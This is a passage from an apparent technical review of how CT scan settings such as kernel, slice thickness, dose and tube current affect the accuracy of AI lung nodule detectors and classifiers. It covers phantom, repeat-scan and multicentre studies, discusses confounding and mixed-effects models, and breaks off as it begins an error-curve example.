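| Standard and lung | 1,961 | 0.98 and 0.98 |

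Sybil's performance did not differ significantly within either pair of kernels. Pairing matters because scores also depend on which patients are scanned. In the table, the gap between Sybil's 0.86 with the bone kernel and 0.98 with the lung kernel more likely comes from the patients than from the kernels, because Sybil scored only 0.84 with the standard kernel in the same group as the bone kernel. The 0.84 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

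The same problem could affect the study's one significant difference. Simon and colleagues compared the best combination, a lung kernel with 2 mm slices, with the worst, a bone kernel with 2.5 mm slices, and found that Sybil's performance differed in predicting cancer two to four years ahead (p = 0.03). If the two combinations came from different patients, differences between the patients could explain this result. The half-millimetre difference in slice thickness is unlikely to explain it, because Sybil did equally well at one year with 2 mm and 5 mm slices.

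### Texture changes more than volume

A radiomics classifier uses numerical features to classify nodules, so researchers can check which of these features change with the CT settings. In *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible*, Erdal, Demirer and colleagues (2019) made 320 versions of each of 23 scans by combining eight slice thicknesses, ten kernels and four doses. They simulated the three lower doses from the raw data. They then measured 28 density and texture features in each nodule and tested which changed significantly between versions.

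| Change, with other settings fixed | Features with no significant change |
|---|---|
| 5 mm to 4 mm slices | 70% |
| 1 mm to 1.5 mm slices | 49% |
| 1 mm to 5 mm slices | 21% |
| Filtered back projection to iterative, smooth kernel | 50% |
| Filtered back projection to iterative, very sharp kernel | 15% |
| Smoothest to sharpest kernel | 4% |

These percentages are averages over nodules and the remaining settings. They probably overstate how many features stayed the same, because a feature that does not change significantly may still change. Erdal and colleagues used the same outline of each nodule for every kernel and dose at a given thickness. A commercial product would usually draw a new outline on each set of images, which could change the features further.

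Volume was much more stable. Compared with each nodule's average over all eight thicknesses, it was 2.2% larger with 1.5 mm slices and 4.2% smaller with 5 mm slices. The difference between the two would change the diameter of an 8 mm nodule by only about 0.17 mm. But the results varied more from nodule to nodule with 5 mm slices, so some nodules would change more. A hospital could find that its software measures nodules consistently after a protocol change and still get different malignancy ratings from a classifier that relies on texture.

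The features were most reproducible with thick slices, a smooth kernel and the full dose, partly because averaging and smoothing remove the fine texture that varies most. Some of that texture may help to identify cancer. For nodules under 1 cm, radiomics classifiers can separate malignant from benign better on thin images with a sharp kernel than on 5 mm images, but the choice seems to matter less for larger nodules. That advantage applies when the training and test images have the same settings, so a classifier trained on thick, smooth images would not necessarily improve if given thin, sharp ones.

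### Real and simulated kernel changes

Each of Soliman's NLST image pairs came from one scan, reconstructed once with a soft kernel (B30f) and once with a sharp one (B80f). Changing the kernel moved 8 of the detector's 155 nodules (5.2%) across a size threshold, but with so few crossings the true share could be from about 3% to 10%.

In the larger group of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), as did 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm.

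Both figures are probably underestimates of how often the recommendation would change. Soliman counted a crossing only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, because repeat measurements of a nodule can differ by that much anyway. This sensibly separates the kernel's effect from ordinary variation, but the guidelines' cut-offs have no such margin, so a shift of 0.3 mm could change the recommendation without counting as a crossing. Soliman also excluded pairs of measurements that differed by more than about 2 mm, in case they belonged to different structures, which may have removed some of the largest errors.

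The detector's confidence in the nodules did not differ significantly between kernels (p = 0.22). Soliman concludes that the kernel affects measurement but not detection. This conclusion is too strong for the data, because the comparison includes only nodules that the detector found with both kernels. It excludes any nodule found with the soft kernel but missed with the sharp one.

Soliman then digitally altered about 180 LIDC-IDRI scans, changing one property at a time. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, especially for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect their measured diameter. Changing the simulated kernel affected the measured diameter but not the confidence. If the two problems are separate, a hospital could not use a single quality score to predict which one to expect. The differences were far too large to be due to chance, but the detector still rarely missed nodules,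 so the lower confidence is better read as a warning sign than as a failure rate.

The simulated kernel change exaggerated the effect on size and understated the effect on texture, which is more relevant to many classifiers. It shifted diameters by about 1 mm, compared with 0.27 mm for the real change. The real change altered the balance of fine and coarse detail about eight times as much as the simulated one did.

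The two experiments also partly conflict. The real sharp kernel raised the amplitude of fine-grained noise about fivefold without lowering the detector's confidence, whereas simulated noise did lower it. Noise from a real kernel may affect the detector less than noise added afterwards by a program, or the real comparison may have left out the nodules that noise hid. Both experiments used one detector and mostly solid nodules, and the detector's confidence could well be less stable for nonsolid ones.

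### Identifying a reconstruction from its pixels

Soliman next asked whether the images alone reveal how a scanner made them. The method measures four properties in small patches of tissue: noise, edge sharpness, the ratio of fine to coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Soliman calls the combined measurements an acquisition fingerprint. A hospital might use one to detect changes in its images when nobody has announced a new protocol.

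The fingerprint distinguished the soft from the sharp kernel on patient scans with an AUC of about 0.95. Soliman also tested it on the phantom images that shared the label "STANDARD". It separated filtered back projection from the iterative method with an AUC of 0.91 at 30% iterative strength and 0.99 at 70%.

The paper's claim that these differences are invisible in the DICOM header is too broad. B30f and B80f are the manufacturer's names for the two kernels, and scanners normally record such names in the header, so the label should have been enough to separate the patient images. In Erdal and colleagues' study, the label also identified the reconstruction method, because Siemens kernel names started with B for filtered back projection and I for iterative reconstruction. Soliman compared the fingerprint with only one header field, and other fields might have helped. The phantom result shows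 that the kernel label alone is not always enough, but the paper does not report how the nodule detector performed on the phantom images.

In another experiment, Soliman tested whether kernels have the same effect on different manufacturers' images. He recorded the activity inside the detector's network for 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners, each in a soft and a sharp version. Switching from soft to sharp shifted this activity in nearly the same direction for every manufacturer, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means identical directions.

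Soliman also trained a simple program to recognise the kernel from the detector's internal activity on three manufacturers' images, then tested it on the fourth manufacturer's. Its AUC was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the layer of the network, about the same as when it was trained and tested on one manufacturer's images. The lowest result for any manufacturer was 0.90, for Toshiba. This is encouraging for reusing a test at another hospital, but Soliman has not yet shown that the four-part fingerprint also carries over between manufacturers, and recognising a kernel is not the same as predicting the errors it will cause.

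### Children scanned at two doses

Testing a real change in dose requires a second scan. Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans* describes a 2024 study by Russell Hardie and colleagues in which 73 patients aged 4 to 20 had a standard scan and a low-dose scan during the same visit. Paediatric radiologists marked 247 nodules of 3 to 30 mm. The researchers ran two freely available detectors, FlyerScan and one from the MONAI project, which also supplied Soliman's detector.

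According to AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids*, the average dose was 1.77 mSv for the standard scans and 0.32 mSv for the low-dose ones. By the square-root rule, the low-dose images would be about 2.4 times as noisy if nothing else changed. The table gives the number of nodules each detector found. The row for nodules of 7 mm or more comes from subtracting the counts for smaller nodules from the totals.

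| Nodule size | FlyerScan, standard | FlyerScan, low dose | MONAI, standard | MONAI, low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 33 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 mm | 46 | 42 | 39 | 30 |
| 5 mm | 38 | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| 6 mm | 27 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 mm or more | 46 | 46 | 56 | 56 |
| All | 190 (76.9%) | 165 (66.8%) | 167 (67.6%) | 154 (62.3%) |

The entire net loss was in nodules of 6 mm or less. This agrees with Soliman's simulation, where noise mainly lowered confidence in small nodules, and shows that on real scans the effect can include missed nodules. Hardie and colleagues suggest that noise hides the subtle features that distinguish a small nodule from a blood vessel. The totals for larger nodules were the same at both doses, but the detectors may not have found the same ones each time.

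Both detectors were trained on scans of adults but tested on children, so their overall sensitivity may be a poor guide to how they perform on adults. The drop in sensitivity between doses is more informative, because the study compared both doses in the same children. But the researchers measured sensitivity at two false positives per scan for both doses. A hospital would normally keep one confidence threshold, so a lower dose could change the number of false positives as well as the number of missed nodules.

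Radiologists also find small nodules hard to see at such doses. AuntMinnie's *Reduced CT dose effective for imaging pediatric cancer patients* reports that three radiologists reading children's scans at 0.3 mSv had sensitivities of 63% to 77% for nodules averaging 3.4 mm. These figures come from a different set of nodules, so they can't show whether people or software did better.

In adults, *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS* (2024) found a smaller drop despite an even larger proportional cut in dose. Forty patients each had a low-dose scan with a dose index of 0.96 mGy and another at 0.12 mGy. With deep-learning reconstruction on both, a detector's sensitivity for nodules of at least 4 mm was 72.1% at the higher dose and 67.4% at the lower. Those percentages fit 31 and 29 of 43 nodules, and the published p-value of 0.50 fits McNemar's test if the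 detector missed two nodules at the lower dose that it had found at the higher dose, and found no new ones. The reconstruction method may have kept many nodules detectable, as it did in phantoms, but with only 43 nodules the true drop in sensitivity could still be 10 percentage points or more.

### Malignancy scores on low-dose and high-resolution scans

Only one of these repeat-scan studies tested a malignancy classifier. In *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Diagnosis Software to Identify Highly Suspicious Pulmonary Nodules*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) examined 113 patients in Tianjin with a nodule of at least 5 mm. Each patient had a low-dose scan of the whole chest, a conventional scan, and a high-resolution scan of the area around the largest nodule. A commercial program found the nodules and gave each one a probability of malignancy.

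The software's malignancy probabilities did not differ significantly between the conventional scan and the combination of low-dose and high-resolution scans. In 24 of the 47 patients with a subsolid nodule (nonsolid or part-solid), the high-resolution scan clearly revealed more signs that radiologists use in diagnosis, such as tiny air bubbles inside the nodule. The median malignancy probability was significantly higher in these patients (56%) than in the other 23 (13%). This difference between patients does not mean that the high-resolution scan raised the probabilities.

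The lack of a significant difference between scans does not show that each patient's score stayed the same. Lv and colleagues list only tests that treat the measurements as coming from separate groups, which loses the main advantage of scanning the same patients. If half the scores had risen by 20 points and the other half had fallen by 20, the medians might have barely changed. The solid nodules' scores also could not have fallen much, since their median probability was only about 2%.

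Even if the scores had changed, the cause would have been hard to identify from this study because many settings differed between the two scans. The low-dose scan used 100 kV, 30 to 50 mAs and a pitch of 0.758, while the high-resolution scan used 120 kV, 190 to 330 mAs and a pitch of 0.399. The kernel, rotation time and field of view also differed. The effect of pitch alone on malignancy scores therefore remains unknown.

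The program marked significantly fewer nodules under 5 mm on low-dose scans than on conventional scans, with no significant difference for larger nodules. This resembles the result in children. However, Lv and colleagues counted the program's marks without reporting how many were real nodules, so part of the difference could be due to fewer false marks on the low-dose scans.

The researchers propose a high-resolution scan for any subsolid nodule that scores above 39.5% on the low-dose images. This cut-off identified 67% of the nodules in which the extra scan revealed more signs, and correctly excluded 83% of the others. The study did not use pathology results as its reference standard, so these figures don't measure how many cancers the program would catch. Because the decision depends on the low-dose score, changing the low-dose protocol could affect which patients get the second scan.

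## Statistical studies of scans from several hospitals

None of the experiments described so far isolates what a real change in tube current or pitch does to a malignancy score. Hospital archives offer another way to look for such effects, because they hold scans that staff made for routine care with whatever settings they used at the time. A biopsy or years of follow-up often showed later whether a nodule was cancer, so researchers can run a classifier on these scans and look for settings associated with wrong answers.

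Archives also cover more combinations of settings than any experiment could. *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening* (Konrad, Nischwitz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 screening centres in 29 countries. The centres named 43 scanner models. Slice thickness ranged from 0.625 to 1.5 mm, and the kernels varied greatly. The reconstruction method was conventional iterative in 30 answers, iterative with deep learning in seven, and filtered back projection in four. Routine chest scans, which the survey did not cover, vary more.

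These studies are limited because nobody assigns the settings at random. The patient's size, the reason for the scan and the age of the scanner all influence the settings and may also influence how hard a nodule is to classify. A setting can therefore be correlated with classification errors without causing them, which statisticians call confounding.

### A model with a term for each patient

Suppose a classifier has rated nodules from many patients and researchers know which ratings were right. If p is the probability of a right answer, a mixed-effects logistic model can take the form

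log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × current + b₂ × pitch + b₃ × thickness + u

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for all patients, while the patient term, u, varies. It is positive for patients whose nodules the software gets right more often than the settings alone would explain. The model assumes that u follows a normal distribution centred on zero.

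If b₃ were −0.4 per millimetre (an invented value), each extra millimetre of slice thickness would multiply the odds of a right answer by e^−0.4, or about 0.67, for the same patient at the same current and pitch. Software with an 80% chance of being right with 1 mm slices would have a 73% chance with 2 mm slices, as the odds fall from 4 to 2.7, and a 45% chance with 5 mm slices.

The model includes a patient term because answers about the same patient are not independent. If five networks each rate one nodule in each of 100 patients, they give 500 answers, but when one network misclassifies a nodule, others probably will too. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same patient, the 500 answers carry about as much information on scan settings as 167 independent ones. A model that ignored this correlation would give confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

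*Fairboard* (2026) used a design of this kind to study 18 segmentation models, which outline regions of a medical image, with data from 569 patients. Its regression included one term for each patient and one for each model, and these terms accounted for a sizable part of the explained variation in performance. The study suggests that unmeasured features of the patients, their lesions or the images may explain this. A patient term can therefore absorb the effect of an unrecorded scan setting without identifying the setting.

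The simple equation has two weaknesses for nodule classifiers. First, it gives each extra millimetre of slice thickness the same effect on the log-odds of a correct answer, whereas the detector in Kang and colleagues' phantom study did worst on the thinnest slices. Second, it combines correct answers on malignant and benign nodules. If noise lowers every malignancy score, the software will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and the coefficient will depend on the proportion of nodules that are malignant. Fitting separate models to malignant and benign nodules avoids the second problem.

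### Fewer errors with more current and thinner slices

Gil, Sanchez and Sanchez (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Radiomic AI Models to Acquisition Parameters?*, applied a mixed-effects model to AI classifiers that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. They tested several architectures on two independent multicentre datasets, one public and one they had collected themselves. They chose the best settings on their own data and then tested that choice on the public data.

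They settled on a tube current of at least 200 mA, a pitch of at most 1.5 and slices at most 1.25 mm thick, which they describe as a balance between diagnostic quality and low radiation dose. The next table gives their results for low-quality and high-quality scans, then shows what these would mean for 1,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant. The ranges in brackets come from raising and lowering each result by its reported spread.

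| | Low-quality scans | High-quality scans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Specificity | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |
| Cancers missed, of 100 | 21 (17–25) | 10 (0–20) |
| False alarms, of 900 benign nodules | 477 (387–567) | 189 (72–306) |
| Failure rate, all errors per nodule | 49.8% | 19.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in false alarms, which fall by 288, while missed cancers fall by 11. Of the nodules the software flags, 14% would be cancer with the low-quality scans and 32% with the high-quality scans. Neither failure rate is impressive by itself, since a program that called every nodule benign would be wrong only 10% of the time, although it would miss every cancer.

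The evidence is stronger for better specificity than for better sensitivity, because only the ranges for missed cancers overlap. How much stronger is unclear, because the abstract does not define the spreads. They could describe differences between architectures, repeated tests or groups of patients. If they are standard deviations, the ranges for false alarms would also overlap at two standard deviations in each direction. The spreads are larger for the high-quality scans, possibly because fewer scans met all three limits.

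Sensitivity and specificity were both higher for the high-quality scans, so the classifiers must have separated malignant from benign cases better. If high-quality images had only raised every malignancy score, sensitivity would have gone up and specificity would have gone down, so a shift in the scores can't explain the whole result. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, the figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.70 for the low-quality scans and 0.93 for the high-quality ones. That is a very large difference for scan settings to make, and it could also arise if the high-quality group happened to contain easier cases.

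Testing the limits on a second dataset guards against chance results. With three settings and many possible cut-offs, some combination will look good by luck in any dataset, but the same combination will seldom look good by luck in another. However, the same confounding can be present in both datasets. If larger patients get more current in the first group of hospitals, they probably do in the second group too.

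Comparing a low-quality group with a high-quality group can't separate the effects of the three settings either. A scan might miss the limits because of its slice thickness, its tube current or both. A hospital deciding whether to use more radiation would want to know which of them matters, because raising the current always increases the dose, while thinner slices can be reconstructed without extra dose if the scanner has kept the raw data.

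### What goes with a high tube current

Automatic exposure control uses a higher tube current for larger patients. Of the 49 centres that answered Konrad and colleagues' question about it, 43 use it for screening. *Relationship between chest lateral width, tube current, image noise, and radiation exposure* (Qian, Joshi and colleagues, 2011) reports how current and noise varied with patient size in 300 heart scans, with 100 patients in each size group.

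| Chest width | Median tube current | Mean noise |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 130 mA | 20.2 HU |
| Medium | 200 mA | 22.0 HU |
| Large | 250 mA | 25.1 HU |

A minimum of 200 mA would exclude most of the small patients and keep most of the large ones. The large patients' images were noisier despite the higher current. In a hospital like this, a regression that left out body size could show more errors at higher current, even though raising the current would improve any given patient's image.

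Across hospitals, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because the protocol depends on the reason for the scan. *Patient size matters* (Barreto, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes two lung screening protocols that one Florida hospital used on the same scanner. The first used a fixed current of 150 mA. The second adjusted the current to the patient, with a target of 25 effective mAs for a reference patient. At the protocol's pitch of 1.2 and rotation time of 0.5 seconds, that target requires only 60 mA. The largest dose index with the second protocol was about twice the average, so probably none of its scans averaged 200 mA.

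In a mixed archive, a cutoff of 200 mA may largely separate screening scans from diagnostic ones. Most people who are screened feel well and have small nodules or none, while people who have diagnostic scans may have symptoms, an earlier cancer or a mass already seen on a chest X-ray. A 25 mm tumour is easier to classify as malignant than a 7 mm one, whatever the current.

*Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a 2024 meta-analysis, provides some evidence in Gil and colleagues' favour. Deep-learning classifiers had a pooled specificity of 84% on nodules found at screening and 70% on nodules found by chance, with sensitivities of 84% and 90% respectively. If the low-current group contained mostly screening patients and the high-current group mostly others, specificity should have been lower in the high-current group. Gil and colleagues found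 it 32 percentage points higher in their high-quality scans. This difference between patients therefore does not explain their result, though other differences could.

A limit on tube current alone also sorts scans poorly by exposure. A scan at 200 mA with a rotation time of 0.25 seconds and a pitch of 1.5 meets the limits for current and pitch but delivers only 33 effective mAs. A scan at 150 mA with a rotation time of 0.5 seconds and a pitch of 0.75 delivers three times as much, 100 effective mAs, but fails the limit for current. Dose also depends on tube voltage. At 100 kV, the Florida hospital's fixed protocol gave a dose index of 2.25 mGy. Raising its current to 200 mA would have given 3.0 mGy, exactly the limit that the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services set for screening a standard-sized patient. At 120 kV, the same current would have exceeded that limit.

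The pitch limit probably contributes little to the improvement, because few ordinary scans exceed it. The Florida protocols used 1.2, and the highest pitch on the GE scanner mentioned earlier is 1.375. Only special fast modes go well beyond 1.5. A dataset with few such scans can't show reliably whether they cause errors. Many scanners also raise the current to compensate for a higher pitch.

The patient term removes none of this confounding. For example, a hypothetical classifier might correctly classify 90% of easy nodules and 60% of hard ones, whatever the settings. If 80% of nodules are easy at a hospital that scans at 250 mA, and 20% are easy at one that scans at 100 mA, the classifier will be right 84% of the time at the first hospital and 66% at the second. The odds of a right answer are then 2.7 times as high at the higher current, even though current has no effect.

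Adding a patient term does not help if each patient has only one scan. In the model, the patient terms average zero at every tube current, so they capture only the differences between patients within each hospital, and the estimated effect of current still includes the difference between the hospitals. A term for how hard the nodule is to classify, such as its size, would correct this error. So would scanning the same patients at both currents and comparing each patient's two scans.

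### Thick slices, older scans and different patients

Slice thickness is confounded with scan date and hospital, as data from *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. The study tested eight models on nine overlapping groups of patients. The next table shows the results for Sybil and for the Brock model, a simple formula that uses facts about the patient, such as age and family history, and a radiologist's description of the nodule, but not the image itself. The screening groups are people who came for screening, and the incidental groups are people whose nodules were found by chance.

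| Group | Scans from | Mean slice thickness | Sybil AUC | Brock AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, screening, with nodules | 2002–2009 | 2.1 mm | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Vanderbilt, screening | 2015–2018 | 0.8 mm | 0.78 | – |
| Vanderbilt, three scans within five years | 2012–2021 | 0.8 mm | 0.76 | – |
| Vanderbilt and its veterans' hospital, incidental | 2003–2017 | 1.8 mm | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Pittsburgh, incidental | 2006–2015 | 2.2 mm | 0.89 | 0.89 |
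| Twelve centres (DECAMP), incidental | 2013–2017 | 1.7 mm | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Colorado, incidental | 2010–2018 | 1.4 mm | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Vanderbilt, biopsied | 2017–2019 | 0.9 mm | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Sybil did best in the two groups with the thickest slices. A straight line fitted through the eight groups would show its AUC rising by about 0.08 with each extra millimetre of thickness. With only eight groups, that slope could easily be due to chance, and there is no reason to think thicker slices help. Sybil was trained on scans from other NLST patients, which gave it an advantage in the NLST group, whose scans date from the 2000s, when thick slices were common. In an archive where the older scans had the harder nodules, the same kind of regression would exaggerate the harm that thick slices do.

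The Brock model gives the clearest evidence that patient mix can lower performance by itself. Scan settings can affect the model only through the radiologist's description of the nodule, yet its AUC ranged from 0.89 in Pittsburgh to 0.50, no better than guessing, among Vanderbilt's biopsied patients. Doctors biopsy a nodule when they can't tell from its appearance whether it is cancer, so the benign nodules in this group also look suspicious. The model relies on size and spiky edges, which do little to distinguish these nodules from cancers.

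The DECAMP group is difficult for another reason. Its organisers matched patients with and without cancer on nodule size, so the most useful single clue could not help distinguish them. The Mayo model, a similar formula that also does not use the image, had an AUC of 0.80 in NLST but 0.57 in DECAMP. A drop this large can therefore occur without any change in scanner settings.

Sybil, which does use the image, scored 0.78 among Vanderbilt's screening patients but 0.62 among its biopsied patients. Both groups came from the same institution in nearly the same years, and their scans had similar slice thickness. Follow-up was one year for the biopsied patients instead of two, which should have made prediction easier. Exposure and kernel may have differed between the groups, but differences between the patients are the more likely cause of the drop, given the Brock model's results.

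A classifier's performance also depends on the type of cancer. In NLST, Sybil's AUC was 0.90 for distinguishing non-small-cell cancers from benign cases and 0.73 for small-cell cancers, which grow faster. The small-cell figure comes from only 18 patients. Still, two hospitals with identical scanners could get different results from the same classifier if they see these cancers in different proportions.

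Sybil's performance dropped from 0.88 in one screening population, NLST, to 0.78 in another, Vanderbilt's programme. Li and colleagues list differences in scanner and protocol among the possible confounders, so either could have contributed to the drop. They also excluded 713 studies of insufficient quality, including scans with slices of 5 mm or more, so they did not test how the models perform on very poor images.

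Gil and colleagues' figures imply a rise in AUC from about 0.70 to 0.93, which is smaller than the range for either Sybil or the Brock model across these groups. Patient mix could therefore produce a gap of that size, although patients with high- and low-quality scans in one dataset are unlikely to differ as much as biopsied patients in Nashville and patients with incidental nodules in Pittsburgh. Better images plausibly account for part of the improvement and easier cases for another part, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much each contributed.

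These studies would be more convincing if they used more datasets. In RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li warns that a single external test set can't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. Similarly, Gil and colleagues tested a set of recommended scan settings on one public dataset, which can't guarantee that the settings will work on other data.

### Three commercial classifiers in Mainz

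Herber, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence models for pulmonary nodule classification*, tested three commercial classifiers: ADVANCE Chest CT, Rayscape Lung CT and InferRead, which was also used in the phantom experiments. The test set contained 158 nodules of 4 to 30 mm from 152 patients at a university hospital in Mainz. About a quarter of the scans came from elsewhere, and the scanners came from five manufacturers. Biopsy or surgery had confirmed every diagnosis: 30 nodules were benign, 67 were lung cancers and 61 were metastases from cancers in other organs. The researchers do not say which results belong to which product.

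| Result for 158 nodules | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated benign | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Rated intermediate | 35 | 48 | 61 |
| Rated malignant | 76 | 46 | 5 |
| No rating | 17 | 44 | 91 |

The models most often failed by giving no clear answer. Model 3 called only six nodules benign or malignant, so Herber and colleagues left it out of the rest of the analysis. The software missed some nodules and detected others without giving a risk, for reasons the vendors did not explain. Poor image quality or thick slices may have contributed. Counting errors only among the rated nodules would leave out all of these cases.

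The other two models had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.57. Their sensitivities were 53% and 70%, and their specificities 67% and 47%, respectively. These figures overstate the models' accuracy because the thresholds were the ones that worked best on the same nodules. The AUCs are close to what Li and colleagues found for biopsied patients, whose nodules are also hard to classify. Metastases made the test even harder, since the vendors had trained the products mainly to recognise cancers that start in the lung.

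Herber and colleagues then used regression to look for factors associated with correct answers. They examined age, sex, contrast agent, scanner manufacturer, slice thickness and several others, but not tube current or pitch. Each regression included only one factor, so none adjusted for the other factors.

The only significant result is hard to interpret. According to the text, one model was more often right on scans taken while the patient held their breath (p = 0.03), but the table of results has no row for breath-holding and lists p = 0.03 for the scanner's manufacturer. The table also contains 14 tests, so even if none of the factors mattered, there would be about an even chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

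Even if breath-holding is the right label, nodule size could explain the link. Patients held their breath for 22 of the 33 nodules measuring 5 to 8 mm (67%) and for 113 of the 125 others (90%), so scans with a breath-hold had a higher proportion of large nodules. Large nodules are easier to recognise, and both models had lower sensitivity for the small ones. Motion could also blur a nodule and cause errors. A regression that included both breath-holding and size might have separated the two effects.

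The results for slice thickness conflict. In a direct comparison, thickness was significantly linked to correct answers for one model (p = 0.02), and it was also linked to whether a model gave a clear answer. In the regressions for correct answers, however, thickness was not significant for either model (p = 0.6 and p = 0.23). For Model 2, the estimated odds ratio was 0.45, so the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high with thicker slices. The p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.7, which includes both a severe reduction in those odds and a modest increase.

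Herber and colleagues found no significant effects from most factors and took this as a sign of some robustness. The study was too small to support that conclusion. With 158 nodules, only 30 of them benign, it could easily have missed effects large enough to matter to a hospital. Most of the scans also had thin slices, with a median of 1 mm and a maximum of 4 mm, which limited what the study could show about slice thickness.

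### Adjusting for the patient

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) reports a larger and better-adjusted analysis, this time of breast screening. The researchers tested 11 AI models and an ensemble of them on 28,278 mammograms from 22,626 women. They analysed sensitivity and specificity separately and adjusted for several clinical factors. Because some women had several examinations, they used generalised estimating equations, which are an alternative to a patient term and estimate average effects across the population.

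The settings were linked to differences of up to 10% in sensitivity and 5% in specificity. These are smaller than the differences between Gil and colleagues' two groups, but the comparison is loose because mammography is a different technique. Even in this large study, only 324 examinations led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, so the sensitivity estimates are based on far fewer examinations than the specificity estimates.

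When the X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the ensemble's specificity was 4.5% lower, while radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. This is unexpected because more X-rays should give a less noisy image. The AI may have been sensitive to some other change in the image, or higher exposures may have been used for breasts that were harder to image in ways that the adjustment did not fully capture. The same uncertainty would apply to a lung study that found an effect of tube current.

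Lung researchers could at least remove the effect of body size, because they can measure it from the scan itself. Barreto and colleagues calculated each patient's water-equivalent diameter, the width of a cylinder of water that would absorb as much radiation as the chest:

diameter = 2 × √((1 + mean HU ÷ 1000) × area ÷ π)

Researchers can calculate a patient's water-equivalent diameter from the area and mean HU inside an outline of the chest on one central slice. A chest with an area of 800 cm² and a mean of −250 HU has a diameter of 27.6 cm, close to the average in the Florida study. Adding this diameter to the regression would let researchers compare patients of the same size who received different tube currents.

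The model would also need to include nodule size, the reason for the scan and the hospital. A term for each hospital would account for stable differences between hospitals, but a hospital that always used one setting would then contribute almost nothing to the estimate of that setting's effect. The kernel is harder to include because Soliman found the same kernel label on images from different reconstruction methods. A regression using that label would treat those images as if they were reconstructed the same way. If a classifier did worse on images from one method, the regression could wrongly attribute the difference to current or slice thickness.

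## Curves that relate error to an image quality score

Researchers could study nodule classifiers using the dose-response curves of pharmacology, treating poor image quality as an exposure that causes errors. A dose-response curve plots the response to a drug against its dose, showing where the drug starts to work and where a larger dose stops adding anything. For nodule classifiers, researchers would give each scan a quality score, a single number that summarises how good the image is, and fit a smooth curve of the failure rate against that score.

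A curve relating error to an image quality score would be more informative than a cut-off. Gil and colleagues' limits on current, pitch and slice thickness divide scans into two groups, but they don't indicate whether a scan that narrowly misses the limits is nearly as good as one that meets them. No one appears to have published a fitted curve of this kind for a nodule classifier or detector, although several studies have measured errors at a series of doses or slice thicknesses.

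### Linear, exponential and logistic forms

Suppose the quality score q runs from 0 for an unusable image to 1 for an excellent one. Three common forms are:

- linear: error = a − b × q
- exponential: error = floor + A × e^(−k × q)
- four-parameter logistic: error = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(s × (q − m)))

In the linear form, every step up in quality removes the same number of errors. This form needs little data, but it eventually predicts failure rates below 0% or above 100%. It can still work over a limited range. The European Society of Radiology's *Robustness of pulmonary nodule radiomic features on CT* describes a study in which a linear model of dose alone could correct many of the numerical features that radiomics classifiers use. The study did not model classifier errors.

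In the exponential form, each equal step up in quality removes the same fraction of the error above the floor, so a step reduces error most for the worst images. This form has no upper limit on error either.

The logistic curve is S-shaped. As image quality improves, it falls from a ceiling, the failure rate on the worst images, to a floor, the failure rate on the best. The midpoint, m, is the quality score at which the failure rate is halfway between the ceiling and the floor. The slope, s, sets how abruptly the rate changes around the midpoint.

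Psychologists use nearly the same curve, called the psychometric function, for human perception. *Learning to Observe* (2019) defines it by a guess rate, a location and a slope, and defines a threshold as the stimulus strength at which people detect the stimulus at a chosen rate. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) applied a four-parameter version to an AI classifier of blood cells. The fitting problem is the same, although the horizontal axis was the classifier's uncertainty rather than image quality.

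The error floor is rarely zero, because some nodules are hard to judge on any image and some reference labels are wrong. Radiologists don't fully reproduce their own or each other's marks, so a detector can't agree with those marks perfectly. *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung cancer screening dataset from Québec, compares one radiologist's marks with a second reading by the same person and with another reader's marks. Both comparisons gave 0.5 to 0.75 disagreements per scan about which nodules were present, counting only nodules of at least 34 mm³ (about 4 mm across).

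The error curve's ceiling depends on how the software fails. If it gives no result and the researchers count that as an error, the ceiling is 100%. If it classifies every nodule as benign, the overall failure rate could fall as the images get worse, because most nodules are benign. Missed cancers and false alarms therefore need separate curves, just as they need separate regression models. Detectors also need two curves. In the phantom experiment by Christe and colleagues, a detector missed more nodules at the lowest dose than at the standard dose, but made fewer false marks (4.9 per scan, compared with 13.7 at the standard dose).

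### Two hospitals with the same average quality

Take an invented classifier with this curve:

error = 0.10 + 0.40 ÷ (1 + e^(10 × (q − 0.5)))

The curve has an error floor of 10%, an error ceiling of 50%, a midpoint at q = 0.5 and a slope of 10, where q is the image quality score. Raising q from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers error by about 10 percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers error by only about 1. The table applies the curve to four imaginary hospitals.

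| Quality of the scans | Mean quality | Failure rate |
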